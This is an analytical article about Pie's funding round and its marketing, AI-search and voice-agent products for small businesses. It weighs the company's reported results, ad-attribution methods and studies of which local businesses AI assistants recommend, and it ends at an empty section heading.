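# Pie's $19.5 million funding round and the business of getting small firms into AI search

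## What Pie sells and who funded it

Pie is a New York company that sells marketing and phone-answering software to small local businesses such as nail salons, auto repair shops, pet groomers and gyms. The software runs a shop's advertisements on map and review services, works to bring the shop's name into the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and picks up the phone when nobody at the shop can. Owners have usually bought marketing help from an agency or done the work themselves after closing. Meanwhile their customers have begun to look for them differently. Someone who would once have typed "nail salon near me" into Google and chosen from a list may now ask an AI assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity that answers questions in prose, often after searching the web. Finding a business this way is AI search. (Pie also uses the name AI Search, with capitals, for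 one of its products.)

On June 30, 2026, Pie announced that it had raised $19.5 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to professional investors after a smaller "seed" round has paid for an early product. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Pie launches with $19.5M to bring AI marketing to small businesses* (2026) lists the other investors as Capital One Ventures, F-Prime Capital, Commerce Ventures, WEX Venture Capital and SciFi VC, PayPal co-founder Max Levchin's fund. The round brought Pie's total funding to $23.7 million, up from $4.2 million. Some headlines, such as LXA's *Pie Raises $23.7M to Bring AI-Powered Growth to Main Street Businesses*, give the total instead of the amount raised in this round. Neither Lightspeed nor the press coverage gave a valuation.

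Lightspeed Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, is separate from Lightspeed Commerce, the listed company whose software for shops and restaurants is the subject of RTTNews' *Lightspeed Commerce Unveils Lightspeed AI*. Another company called Pie makes an app for planning social events. It raised an $11.5 million Series A in September 2024, bringing its total funding to $24 million, according to Wilson Sonsini (2024), the law firm that advised on the deal. The two Pies have similar funding totals, so it is easy to confuse them in a careless search.

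Pie presented the June announcement as its exit from "stealth", the period in which a startup works without publicity. The company had been quiet but not really secret. A portfolio entry by the web designer Mason Price, titled *Pie* and dated April 17, 2026, described a full public website for the company, with customer testimonials and buttons for owners to book a demo or try the service for free.

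### One customer, three products

Someone new to a neighborhood might ask ChatGPT to recommend a nearby nail salon and get back a few names with a sentence or two about each. The assistant may draw on the salons' own websites, articles and reviews, and business listings, which are entries on services such as Google Maps or Yelp with a firm's hours, address, photos and reviews. Another person who asks the same question may get different names, so a salon's standing in AI search is best measured by its appearance rate, the share of repeated AI answers to a given question that name it.

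Pie tries to raise that share with a product called AI Search. The software improves a business's profiles and creates content to help local people discover it, according to PYMNTS's *Pie Raises $19 Million to Bring AI to Main Street Businesses* (2026), which quotes the company's June press release. It also keeps listings current so that the owner doesn't have to, according to *America Runs on Small Business* (2026), Lightspeed Venture Partners' post about its investment. Marketers call such work generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing a firm's web pages, listings or mentions so that AI assistants name or cite it more often. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, cautioned that the way assistants rank businesses remains unstable and largely undocumented. A salon that buys AI Search is therefore paying to influence another company's system, whose ranking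 rules neither the salon nor Pie can see.

The newcomer might also open Google and search for "nail salon near me". The local pack, a short block of map results, appears near the top of the page, and businesses can buy some of the places in it. Growth, Pie's second product, buys advertising on Google Maps, Yelp and Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. According to the notes for *An Amazing New Marketing Tool*, a podcast interview with Pie's team on Audible, the owner links the salon's Google Business Profile, the listing a firm manages for itself on Google. The software then picks the search phrases to bid on, produces the ads and decides which competitors to target. The notes are promotional and include a discount offer, but they also report that Pie's chief executive, Syed Ali, recommended capping spending at $15 a day, or about $450 a month, because returns diminish beyond that.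 A seller of advertising has little obvious reason to recommend a cap, but the advice makes sense for a nail salon. Only so many people within driving distance want a manicure on a given day, and once the ads have reached them, further money goes to people less likely to book.

Advertisers judge such campaigns by return on ad spend, which is the sales credited to advertising divided by its cost. MoeGo, a company that makes software for pet groomers and now resells Pie's services, gives the example of $100 in ads that bring in $1,000 in revenue, a return of 10x. But an ad can get credit for a sale that would have happened anyway. For example, a new customer might search for a salon by name because a friend recommended it, then tap the ad at the top of the page. The salon would pay for the click, and the ad would get credit for the sale. Owners want to buy incremental sales, which would not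 have happened without the advertising, but return on ad spend does not separate them from the rest. Pie says it aims for "net-new demand", which amounts to a promise of incremental sales.

After finding the salon, a newcomer will often phone, and on a busy Saturday everyone who could answer may be with a customer. Pie's third product, Front Desk, is meant for these calls. It is a voice agent, an AI system that can hold a phone conversation and take actions such as booking an appointment. Pie launched it on the day the funding was announced. In April, Price's entry had listed it as "Voice AI", still to come, alongside AI Search and a product then named "Ads".

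PPC Land observed that most vendors sell either visibility or call handling, and that Pie sells both because advertising that makes a phone ring is wasted if nobody answers. An ordinary ad platform can count clicks or taps on the "call" button but cannot track what happens next. A company that also answers the phone knows whether the caller booked and can adjust the advertising budget accordingly. Lightspeed's post describes the product as shifting money toward the ads that bring in customers and away from those that do not.

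### The founders and the first product

Ali started Pie with Akhil Mantripragada, its chief technology officer. They met at Toast, which makes tills, payment terminals and software for restaurants. Both worked on Toast's New Ventures team, where Ali led business development and Mantripragada led engineering. PPC Land reported that the team launched three products, including Toast's first AI product, Benchmarking, which let restaurants compare their performance with that of similar businesses and use the comparison to set prices. The two saw the opening for Pie while building an AI product for restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Pie raises $19.5M to keep small businesses visible in AI search* (2026).

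Both founders also worked at Square, which sells card readers and payment software to small merchants. Lightspeed emphasizes that Ali learned there how to win over the platforms that small businesses run on, which is close to what Pie does now. The 15 years of experience that Pie advertises combines the two founders' careers.

Pie's founders say business owners kept telling them they had plenty of software but no steady flow of new customers. Agencies promised customers but could charge $2,500 to $5,000 a month, on long contracts. This is the founders' own account of their market, and the agency prices come from Pie's press release, but it is plausible that a single-location salon could not afford those fees.

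Pie was founded in 2025, according to Lightspeed Venture Partners' portfolio page, *Pie*, and Digital Transactions' *Eye on AI* (2026), a payments trade column, though some company profiles list 2024. Pie released its first product in late 2025 and said in June 2026 that it already had thousands of customers, most of whom had come through referrals and partner companies. Jasmine Sheena's report for Marketing Brew, *Marketing startup Pie attracts latest investor*, names Supercuts, Massage Envy and European Wax Center among the clients listed on Pie's website. Such chains consist largely of franchises, so a listing need not mean that the whole chain has signed up. The Supercuts customer Pie quoted in June was an executive of Moxie Management Group, a franchise operator with 65 salons.

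### Selling through other companies' software

Pie sells directly to owners, but it expects much of its growth to come through vertical software, which is built to run one kind of business. Its two named partners are Tekmetric, which auto repair shops use to manage repair orders, customer records and payments, and MoeGo, which pet groomers use for scheduling and much of their other daily administration. Tekmetric serves more than 15,000 shops and MoeGo more than 10,000 businesses. Only some of those customers use Pie, and MoeGo did not disclose how many of its own do when it and Pie publicized their partnership in August.

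The arrangement appeals to Pie because it is a cheap way to reach 25,000 owners. Persuading them one at a time would take a large sales force, and they have already heard many marketing pitches. An offer inside a program they open every morning costs little to make and benefits from the program's reputation. PPC Land remarked that the threat to a small local agency is now "a checkbox inside a shop management system".

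In its June announcement, Pie offered its partners better customer retention, additional software revenue and double-digit increases in transaction-based revenue. Many vertical software companies process their customers' card payments and keep a small part of each one. Suppose a repair shop takes $100,000 a month on cards and its software company keeps half a percent, or $500. If new customers lift the shop's card sales to $115,000, the software company earns $575 without raising its rate. The extra $75 is trivial, but it adds up across thousands of shops. At a fixed rate, though, transaction revenue can grow by a tenth or more only if the merchants' card sales grow as fast, so Pie's promise to its partners depends on the sales growth it reports for its customers.

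Vertical software also holds records that ad platforms lack. Google can see that someone tapped an ad for a brake repair, while the shop's own system records who came in and what they paid. In April, Tekmetric (2026) announced Tekmetric Digital Ads, which builds on this connection and places a shop near the top of Google Maps and Yelp results. The owner can see a campaign's ad spending, calls, average repair order and gross profit on one dashboard, according to *Tekmetric Unveils New Platform Innovations at Tektonic 2026* (2026), a report from the company's conference in the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench. Jared Haleck, Tekmetric's chief product officer, said there that shops had hired agencies and struggled to tell how much of their spending turned into revenue.

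Tekmetric's April announcement does not mention Pie, but it offers a free 30-day trial and $300 in advertising credit, the same as the free first month and $300 credit on Pie's website. Pie named Tekmetric as a partner less than three months later. Pie's technology therefore probably runs Digital Ads, though neither company has confirmed it. MoeGo has a trial version of a similar product, MoeGo Ads, which combines Google advertising with AI search optimization. It also carries only MoeGo's name, so a groomer could be a Pie customer without having heard of Pie.

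### Why payments companies invested

On August 4, 2026, five weeks after the Series A, Pie disclosed a further investment from Amex Ventures, the venture capital arm of American Express. Pie declined to tell Sheena the amount. PPC Land found no statement of the valuation or closing date, or of whether the investment extended the Series A or was separate. Pie's total funding therefore exceeds $23.7 million by an unknown amount. The company plans to spend the money on its platform, product plans, partnerships and staff, according to Localogy's *Amex Ventures Investment in Pie Fuels SMB Intelligent Automation*.

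Amex Ventures joined the venture arms of two other payments businesses, a pattern PPC Land pointed out: Capital One, a bank and large card issuer, and WEX, a business-payments company best known for fuel cards. Their parent companies earn money when small merchants take card payments or when the owners carry business cards, so a service that brought a salon more customers would also bring its payments partners more transactions. They also already deal with the small firms that Pie wants to reach, and an investment can be a first step toward offering them the startup's product. Nearly two-thirds of Amex Ventures' portfolio companies have had a commercial relationship with American Express, according to American Express' *How Amex Ventures Is Supporting the Era of Agentic Commerce* (2026). Coverage of the August investment reports no such arrangement for Pie.

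All this explains the investors' interest better than it supports Pie's claims about its results. A payments company with a small stake loses little if the investment fails, and it learns something about its merchants either way.

### Lightspeed's argument

Lightspeed, the lead investor, explained its case for Pie in a post on the day of the announcement. The post says the United States has more than 36 million small businesses, which spend about $640 billion a year trying to grow. Lightspeed argues that much of this money is wasted because the knowledge of what works is scattered. Ad platforms charge for clicks but never track whether anyone bought something, point-of-sale software records purchases but doesn't use the data, and agencies send reports that seldom identify a single new customer. According to the post, Pie would connect these sources and run by itself once switched on. It would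 also improve with use, since lessons from winning customers for one business could help the next. Lightspeed calls this "Small Business recursive self-improvement", borrowing a term that AI researchers use for AI that builds better AI, but the post describes the more familiar advantage of pooling data from many customers.

Lightspeed owns part of Pie and gains if others believe the argument, and it notes in its post that it has not verified information from third parties. The market figures deserve particular caution. Lightspeed cites no source for the $640 billion in spending, which would average nearly $18,000 a year for each of 36 million businesses. That is high for a group that includes freelancers and other one-person firms with no premises and no receptionist to replace.

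The claim that the data is scattered is better supported, because Tekmetric's customers made the same complaint independently. Linking an ad to a later payment would improve on counting clicks, but it would not show whether the customer would have come anyway.

Learning across businesses should help most where Pie's customers do not compete. A groomer in Ohio loses nothing if an ad that worked there also works for a groomer in Texas. But two nail salons on the same street compete for the same few places in the local pack and in ChatGPT's answer, and Pie cannot put both first.

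Lightspeed has also backed Profound, which helps big brands appear in AI answers. It led Profound's $96 million round in February 2026, at a $1 billion valuation, according to Fortune's *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million* (2026). Aaron Frank, the Lightspeed partner responsible for the Pie investment, described finding customers as an entry point and said the broader aim was a platform for more of a small firm's daily operations. That would take Pie into work that partners such as Tekmetric and MoeGo now do themselves.

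## The results Pie and its partners report

Pie's case that its service works consists of two company-wide figures, a handful of customer stories and two averages for advertising returns, one from an investor and the other from MoeGo. Apart from a salon owner who spoke to a magazine, the main sources of these numbers all have a business interest in Pie. Nobody has published the underlying data. None of the figures measures how often ChatGPT or another assistant names Pie's customers, so they provide little evidence about AI search.

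### Calls and sales growth

Pie says it has brought small businesses more than 100,000 phone calls since it released its first product in late 2025. It also says it has thousands of customers. The average would be about 50 calls per business if it has 2,000 customers, or about 20 if it has 5,000. Pie does not say how many callers booked anything, and some were presumably regular customers asking about opening hours.

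Localogy says all of these calls went to pet-care firms reached through MoeGo, while SiliconANGLE and The Next Web say they went to Pie's customers in general. Localogy is almost certainly mistaken, because Pie was already claiming 100,000 calls in June, and the results MoeGo announced in August covered only the first few weeks of its work with Pie.

Pie's other company-wide figure is sales growth of 15% to 20% a year. In June, Pie said that customers "typically" see such growth, and in August it said that "many" had achieved it. PPC Land noted the change and pointed out that the two words differ in meaning. "Typically" suggests that the median customer grows by about that much, whereas "many" might mean 300 businesses out of 3,000. The new wording may be a copywriter's choice, or Pie may have found that it couldn't support the old one. Either way, the August version is safer to rely on.

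No customer could have used Pie for a full year by June 2026, so Pie must have calculated the figure by comparing a shorter period, perhaps a month or a quarter, with the same period a year earlier. This accounts for seasonal swings, such as the rush for pedicures before summer, but not for a price increase, an extra stylist or the closure of a nearby rival. Pie also doesn't say whether it counted customers who had left, and owners whose sales were falling were probably the most likely to leave.

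It is also unclear which product accounts for the figure. Front Desk, the phone-answering service, launched on the day Pie published it, so it can have contributed little or nothing. Pie has not reported separate results for the other two products, advertising and AI Search.

### What individual customers say

The most detailed story comes from the owner of a Los Angeles nail salon, who told the business magazine Inc. that Pie costs her $359 a month. According to The Next Web's summary, the salon then took in an extra $10,000 to $12,000 a month, and she could afford more staff and nail tables.

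This is much better than Pie's usual claim of 15% to 20% growth, unless the salon is large. The increase would match that claim only if the salon was already taking in $50,000 to $80,000 a month. A salon with monthly sales of $30,000 would have grown by a third or more. Companies tend to put their happiest customers forward for interviews, so her results are a poor guide to what other salons should expect. The salon also added staff and tables, which would have raised sales on their own if it had been turning people away on Saturdays. The Next Web gives no dates that would separate their effect from Pie's.

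Even so, Pie could be worth the money if it caused only part of the increase. Suppose the salon keeps 40 cents of each additional dollar of sales after paying for wages and supplies. About $900 in extra monthly sales, less than a tenth of the reported increase, would then cover the $359 fee. If she also spends $15 a day on advertising, the most Pie's chief executive recommends, she would need about $2,000 in extra monthly sales.

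Moxie Management Group, the Supercuts franchise operator, could provide better evidence because it runs 65 salons. Moxie's vice president, Jason Siska, said in Pie's June release that his company controlled its monthly spending, avoided agency retainers and saw "measurable results", but he gave no figures. Mercury Fund, a Houston venture capital firm that invested in Pie early, published a different version of the testimonial the same day in its post *Closing the Attribution Gap*. That version opens with the same sentence about marketing becoming simple to manage, but then reports "double-digit year-over-year sales growth" across Moxie's locations.

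Double-digit growth at a company of that size would be impressive, but judging Pie's contribution requires a comparison with similar salons. The contribution would look small if other Supercuts salons in the same cities grew by 9% over the same period, and it might be larger than Moxie's own growth if they shrank. Both versions of the quotation omit how long the salons had been using Pie and how they had been growing before.

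Mercury Fund also quotes the owner of Noor Beautique, a beauty business, who reported more revenue, calls and walk-ins, with over 300 store visits "so far". She gives no revenue figure. A store visit is closer to a sale than a click on an ad, but some of those visitors may have been regulars.

### The 15-fold return

MoeGo co-founder Emma Chen said in August that participating pet-care businesses had averaged a 15x return on ad spend in the first few weeks, meaning $15 in credited sales for each dollar of advertising. Five weeks earlier, Mercury Fund had reported an average of 7x for Pie's early customers.

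Both averages could be correct. Pet grooming may suit this kind of advertising unusually well, since owners search for a groomer nearby and are often ready to book. The two companies may also count sales differently. The result depends on the rule that links a sale to an ad, according to *Return on ad spend*, a glossary entry from the marketing software company PowerChord. One rule might count only the appointment a customer books right after tapping the ad, while another might count everything that customer buys in the following month. MoeGo and Mercury Fund have not described their rules.

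PPC Land also noted that MoeGo did not say how many businesses took part or how widely their results varied, and that nobody outside the partnership has checked the figure. The variation matters because a few exceptional results can pull up an average. If nine groomers each had a 5x return and one had a 105x return, the headline average would be 15x, three times what nine of the ten got.

The first few weeks are also unusual because businesses that try a new product early tend to be keen on marketing and may already have good reviews and well-kept listings. Some may have used the $210 in Google advertising credit that MoeGo offered businesses on its waiting list. MoeGo has not said whether it counted that credit as ad spending. If it didn't, the reported return would be too high.

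### Is MoeGo Ads the same product?

MoeGo publishes prices for MoeGo Ads but doesn't name Pie on its product page or help page. The evidence of a connection comes from Sheena, who reported that MoeGo had embedded Pie's tools in its software, and Chen, who presented the 15x return as a result of the partnership.

MoeGo Ads also works like Pie's Growth product. A groomer connects a Google Business Profile, and the software handles the keywords, ads and bidding. One of MoeGo Ads' features is called AI Search. MoeGo Ads is very probably Pie's technology under MoeGo's name, although neither company has said so outright.

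However, a groomer who pays for MoeGo Ads gets less than Pie's full range. On its help page, MoeGo describes its AI Search as a way to track how a business appears in AI assistants' answers, whereas Pie promises to improve that appearance. MoeGo Ads also includes tools for answering Google reviews and updating a business's profile, but MoeGo doesn't list phone answering among its features.

### Prices, and what they replace

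| Option | Monthly price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing agency | $2,500 to $5,000 | Pie |
| Marketing agency | $500 to $1,500 | MoeGo |
| Pie, as one Los Angeles salon buys it | $359 | The salon's owner, via The Next Web |
| MoeGo Ads, subscription only | $99 per location | MoeGo |
| MoeGo Ads with the minimum advertising | About $309 | MoeGo |

MoeGo charges $99 a month for each salon, boarding or daycare location, or for all of a company's mobile grooming vans together. Advertising is extra and starts at $7 a day, or $210 for a 30-day month. There is no contract. Pie's website lists no regular price, according to PPC Land.

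Pie and MoeGo appear to sell the same technology, yet their figures for what agencies charge do not overlap. The two companies may be describing different kinds of agencies. A freelancer who runs Google ads for one groomer does far less than a firm that also designs the ads and manages the whole account, and PPC Land noted that agencies in Pie's price range usually provide these extra services. In the release that PYMNTS quoted, Pie also said only that agencies "can charge" $2,500 to $5,000, not that they usually do.

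The apparent saving depends heavily on which agency fees Pie's price is compared with. Mason Price, who designed Pie's website, wrote in April that the service cost roughly 5% of what a traditional agency charges. Using Pie's range for agency fees, that would be $125 to $250 a month, less than the $359 the Los Angeles salon pays. The salon's payment is 7% to 14% of the agency fees Pie gives, but 24% to 72% of those MoeGo gives. Pie is cheaper than an agency by either measure, though a groomer who had been paying $500 a month would save much less than the advertising suggests.

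Most small firms may not be paying an agency. Mercury Fund says more than 66% of small business owners spend less than $1,000 a year on marketing, though it gives no source. A full year of MoeGo Ads at the minimum budget costs about $3,700 before the introductory offer. An owner who now spends $1,000 would have to spend at least $2,700 more, and new sales would have to cover the increase because there is no agency bill to cancel. Mercury Fund's figure is another reason to doubt Lightspeed Venture Partners' $640 billion spending estimate.

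### When a month of advertising pays for itself

After the free month, a groomer pays $99 for the subscription and at least $210 for advertising, for a minimum total of $309. If MoeGo's 15x average holds, $210 in ads gets credit for $3,150 in sales.

The groomer must spend some of that money on the extra appointments, mainly on wages and supplies, and the share left over is the margin. Amazon Ads' *Ads Math*, a guide for advertisers, recommends using the margin to calculate the lowest return at which an ad avoids a loss. If the margin is 40%, sales of $3,150 leave $1,260, and the groomer has $951 after paying the $309.

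That profit assumes that none of the customers would have come without the ads. If some of them would have, the groomer needs to know what share of the credited sales must be incremental for the month to break even:

break-even share = total cost ÷ (margin × credited sales) = $309 ÷ (0.40 × $3,150) ≈ 25%

About a quarter of the credited sales, or $772.50, must therefore be incremental. The requirement changes a good deal with the margin and the reported return:

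| Margin | Share that must be incremental at 15x | Share that must be incremental at 7x |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | More than 100% |
| 40% | 25% | 53% |
| 60% | 16% | 35% |

At Mercury Fund's 7x average, a groomer with a 40% margin would need more than half of the credited sales to be incremental. With a 20% margin, the groomer would lose money that month even if all the credited sales were incremental.

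At an assumed $75 each, $3,150 is 42 appointments, of which 11 would have to be appointments the groomer would not otherwise have had. The advertising would cost only $5 per booking. If each tap on an ad cost $1, one tap in five would have to lead to an appointment. That rate is possible when people are searching for a groomer nearby, but one would also expect it if regular customers were tapping the ad to find the phone number.

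Repeat visits could make the ads more valuable than this one-month calculation suggests. Dogs need regular grooming, and three new clients who each came four times in a year would cover the $309. Discounts would reduce the return. Mercury Fund says Pie can place live offers on Google Maps, such as $10 off a first repair diagnostic. If the groomer took $10 off all 42 appointments, the discounts would cost $420, twice as much as the ads, and some of that money would go to people who were coming anyway.

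### Finding out which sales are new

Mercury Fund calls Pie's attribution "automatic and precise" because Pie handles both the advertising and the data from the shop's till. But matching an ad to a payment, even perfectly, cannot show whether the customer would have come without the ad.

The problem is greatest with the customers Pie most wants to reach. According to the podcast notes on Audible, someone who searches Google Maps for "boutique near me" is worth ten times as much as someone scrolling through social media. The searcher is more likely to buy, but also more likely to find a boutique without an ad.

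Comparing sales before and after an owner signs up doesn't solve this. Owners often look for marketing help after a bad few months, and sales may then recover whatever they do. Others sign up because they have just hired someone or opened a second location, when sales would probably have grown anyway.

A randomized experiment gets around these problems. The researcher picks at random which shops or areas receive the advertising, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike, and then compares their total sales. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis switched off eBay's Google search ads in a randomly chosen group of American metropolitan areas and left them running elsewhere. Conventional analysis of the sales records had put the return on investment above 1,600%, even after adjusting for differences between places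 and dates. The experiment put it at minus 63%, so eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the ads.

eBay had spent much of its ad budget on frequent shoppers, who bought just as much without the ads. When it stopped advertising against searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came through the free results instead. New and infrequent shoppers did respond to the ads. That is more hopeful for Pie, because a groomer, unlike eBay, which almost everyone had heard of, may be unknown even to people living nearby.

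A second experiment is closer to Pie's business. Weijia Dai and Michael Luca, in *Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (2016), gave more than 7,000 randomly chosen restaurants three months of advertising on Yelp, one of the services where Pie buys ads. These restaurants had 25% more views of their Yelp pages, 13% more calls and 5% more reviews than restaurants that received no advertising. The increase in reviews suggests that some additional diners came. Dai and Luca estimated that the ads would pay for themselves on average, though the effects disappeared as soon as the advertising stopped.

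Advertising can bring local businesses customers they would not otherwise have had, so Pie's basic offer is plausible. Sales growth of 15% to 20% from advertising alone would still be surprising, given how modestly reviews rose in the Yelp experiment. However, Pie also advertises on Google Maps and Nextdoor, which could make the effect larger.

MoeGo could run such a test cheaply. It had a waiting list for MoeGo Ads, and could admit businesses from such a list in random order, then compare those that had started with those still waiting. Its scheduling software should already hold both groups' appointment records. Randomizing whole towns would be better than randomizing individual groomers, because an ad that sends a customer to one groomer may take that customer from another on the waiting list. The comparison would then count the same customer twice, as a gain for the first business and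 a loss for the second.

Moxie could do something similar with its 65 salons by turning Pie off in about half of them for two months. If sales growth normally varies between salons with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the test could measure Pie's effect to within about 7 points either way. That would be enough to detect growth of 15% to 20%, but the test could easily miss an effect of 5%. With 1,000 businesses in each group, the margin of error would fall to a little over 1 point.

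A single owner cannot get such a clear answer but can still learn something, because MoeGo lets customers pause their campaigns at any time. The owner could toss a coin every two weeks for several months to decide whether the ads run, then compare total calls and bookings from every source with the ads on and off. According to PPC Land, Google Analytics has been able to import calls, bookings and direction requests from a Business Profile since June 8, so the owner can get a count that doesn't come from Pie. If Pie credits its ads with 40 calls in two weeks but the phone rings no more often than when the ads are off, those calls would probably have come anyway.

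## Which local businesses AI assistants recommend

Without figures from Pie on AI search, the best evidence on which businesses assistants recommend is four audits from 2026. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants thousands of questions and recorded the businesses or brands in the answers. The assistants left out most businesses in each local market. They named businesses with many reviews more often, but the audits can't show whether gaining reviews would get a shop named.

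### How an assistant finds a groomer

When a dog owner in Boise asks ChatGPT for the best groomer nearby, the model first determines whether to search the web or answer from its training. It may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google and Anthropic describe the same step for Gemini and Claude in their developer documentation. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, found that ChatGPT searched for every "near me" question when they supplied a city. Without one, it usually requested a ZIP code or city instead.

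Next, the model turns the question into one or more search queries. It has to replace "near me" with a place name, and ChatGPT can estimate the user's location from the device's IP address. In OpenAI's example, a San Francisco user's request for good restaurants nearby becomes "top restaurants San Francisco". If that user has told ChatGPT they are vegan and its memory feature is on, it may search for vegan restaurants. Likewise, the owner of an elderly poodle and the owner of a puppy might type the same question but trigger different searches.

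The queries then go to search engines and databases of businesses. OpenAI sometimes uses outside search companies, and it may share a user's location with firms that supply business listings. OpenAI tells business and education customers on a help page that Bing may receive their queries. OpenAI also licenses reviews, ratings and photos from Yelp, as Axios reported in *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (July 2026).

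Gemini can search Google, and app developers can also connect it to Google Maps. Google says Maps then supplies places, reviews, photos, addresses and opening hours. Google ranks places on Maps mainly by relevance, distance and prominence, so a business that does well there may also do well in Gemini's answers. Claude uses web searches, which developers can tie to an approximate location such as a city. It can search several times before answering.

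Finally, the model chooses a few businesses from this material and writes the answer, usually with links to some of its sources. The companies say less about how it chooses than about the earlier steps. OpenAI says only that it ranks search results on multiple factors and does not guarantee placement.

A citation is a link to a source, and an AI assistant can recommend a business without citing its website. ChatGPT might recommend a groomer in Boise, for example, and link to a local newspaper's list of the city's best groomers but not to the groomer's own site. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri checked the sources behind brand names in AI answers for *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026). In 36% of cases, the name appeared only on pages the brand did not own.

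### Yelp's lead over its rivals

In its August article about Pie, PPC Land wrote that Yelp receives 3.4 times more AI citations than any rival. The number comes from *The LLMs Have Spoken*, a post by the marketing agency Foundation Marketing about its research with AirOps, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. The two companies counted links to Yelp, the Better Business Bureau, Angi, Thumbtack, HomeAdvisor and Nextdoor in the last three months of 2025. Yelp had the most, with 512,680, followed by the Better Business Bureau with 149,710.

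The comparison left out Google Maps and TripAdvisor, as PPC Land noted when the study came out, so "any rival" means any of five websites. Foundation Marketing inflated the result further in a newsletter, to 3.4 times "every competitor combined". Its own figures put Yelp at about 1.3 times the other five combined.

Yelp's lead also varies greatly between assistants. About two-thirds of its citations came from Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in prose. On ChatGPT, Yelp came third with 25,681 citations, behind the Better Business Bureau (68,617) and Angi (44,356). On Gemini it came last, with 49. Pie says its AI Search product works on answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Yelp led on Perplexity but not on ChatGPT, and the study did not cover Claude.

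In another of the study's datasets, Yelp had only about 300,000 of the 318 million citations from September to November 2025, or 0.1%. Either most of the questions had little to do with local businesses, or other websites supplied nearly all the sources for local questions.

Foundation Marketing ends its post by urging owners to claim their Yelp pages and does not say who paid for the research. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, said Yelp had released the research. Yelp benefits from the research's conclusion because it sells its data to AI companies. ChatGPT may use Yelp more now than it did in the study, which used data from before Yelp's deal with OpenAI.

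Yext, which sells software for managing business information online, came to a different conclusion. It reported that 44% of AI citations went to businesses' own websites, 42% to listings and only 8% to reviews and social media, according to Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine. Yext may count a Yelp page as a listing, so the two studies may not conflict, but each favors sources that its backers have a business interest in. Yext's *AI Citation Analysis Spring '26 Update* (2026) also found that ChatGPT's search favored listings, while Claude used the most varied sources. A nail salon that puts all its effort into Yelp is therefore taking a risk, although Yelp got 9.4 times as many citations as StyleSeat, a booking service for the beauty trade.

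### A census of restaurants in Bali

Citations show which websites an assistant uses, but not how many businesses it leaves out. Measuring that requires a list of every business in the market. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) uses Google's database of places to list 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali.

Over seven days, Pitenin put 96 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. The questions came from eight imaginary customers, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café and a couple planning a date. Each customer asked about both areas in six wordings. Pitenin repeated every question several times and collected 2,208 answers.

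The answers contained 9,791 recommendations, enough to name every venue twice, but they covered only 689 venues. None of the four assistants recommended the other 85.6%. Many of those may have been obscure, but the assistants also never recommended 72.6% of the venues with at least 50 Google ratings. Among the venues they did recommend, the recommendations were spread widely. The most recommended venue, a coffee shop in Ubud, received 1.9% of the recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%.

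Pitenin calls 85.6% a minimum because the list lacks some food stalls and other small venues that assistants would hardly ever name. But the figure also depends on the questions. Someone asking for sushi might have heard about restaurants that were never named to the eight imaginary customers. Asking the same questions more times would also have produced new names. When Pitenin repeated some of them two weeks later, only 47% of the venues named in either round were named in both.

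An assistant often gives a different list when someone repeats a question, even on the same day. Pitenin measured the overlap by dividing the number of venues on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of five with two names in common score 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The average ranged from 0.22 for Claude, which Pitenin limited to two searches per answer, to 0.45 for Gemini. The lists differed about as much after two weeks as within the first week, which suggests most of the variation is random.

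An owner who asks ChatGPT once therefore learns very little. If a salon appears in 20% of answers, a single check will miss it four times out of five, and ten checks will all miss it about 11% of the time. The owner also needs to check more than one assistant, because only eight of Pitenin's venues made the top 20 of all four.

Norly, the company that funded and conducted the study, sells hospitality businesses tools for managing reviews and improving their visibility in AI answers. It benefits if owners believe that most venues don't appear in those answers and that reviews help. Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, which left less room for bias. Some of the results also don't help Norly sell its tools. For example, Pitenin expected a listing in the location database Foursquare to help a venue get recommended, but found no sign that it did.

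### Reviews, websites and star ratings

Pitenin also examined which features set the recommended venues apart, and reported the results as odds ratios. Venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of appearing in an answer as otherwise similar venues without one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a café that appears in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99. If that café has no website, a similar café with one would appear in about 1.9% of answers.

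The odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the chances only when an event is rare, as it is here. If the chance were 50%, an odds ratio of 1.92 would raise it to 66% rather than nearly doubling it.

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For star ratings and counts such as the number of reviews, Pitenin's ratios compare venues one standard deviation apart, which is roughly how far a typical venue is from the average.

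| Feature of the venue | Odds ratio for being recommended | Odds ratio for being named first, among recommended venues |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| More reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists its prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| More mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (no clear difference) |
| Higher star rating | 0.89 (no clear difference) | 1.17 |

Star ratings were not clearly linked to whether assistants recommended a venue, but higher-rated venues were more likely to come first among those in an answer. Pitenin calls the rating the strongest signal for the order, although the number of reviews had a higher odds ratio in the same analysis.

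Pitenin's explanation is that a web search mostly finds venues that other pages describe, and quality matters only when the model ranks the venues it has found. This fits how the companies say their assistants work, but the study did not test it.

These comparisons don't show that building a website would get a restaurant recommended. Only a randomized experiment could settle that. A well-managed restaurant that has been open for ten years probably has a website, a price list and hundreds of reviews, and people may write about it because they like it. Pitenin adjusted for the number of reviews and web mentions but could not measure how well each business was run. The website may be partly a sign of a well-run restaurant, in which case a struggling one would gain less from building its own than these comparisons suggest.

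### Closed restaurants and old addresses

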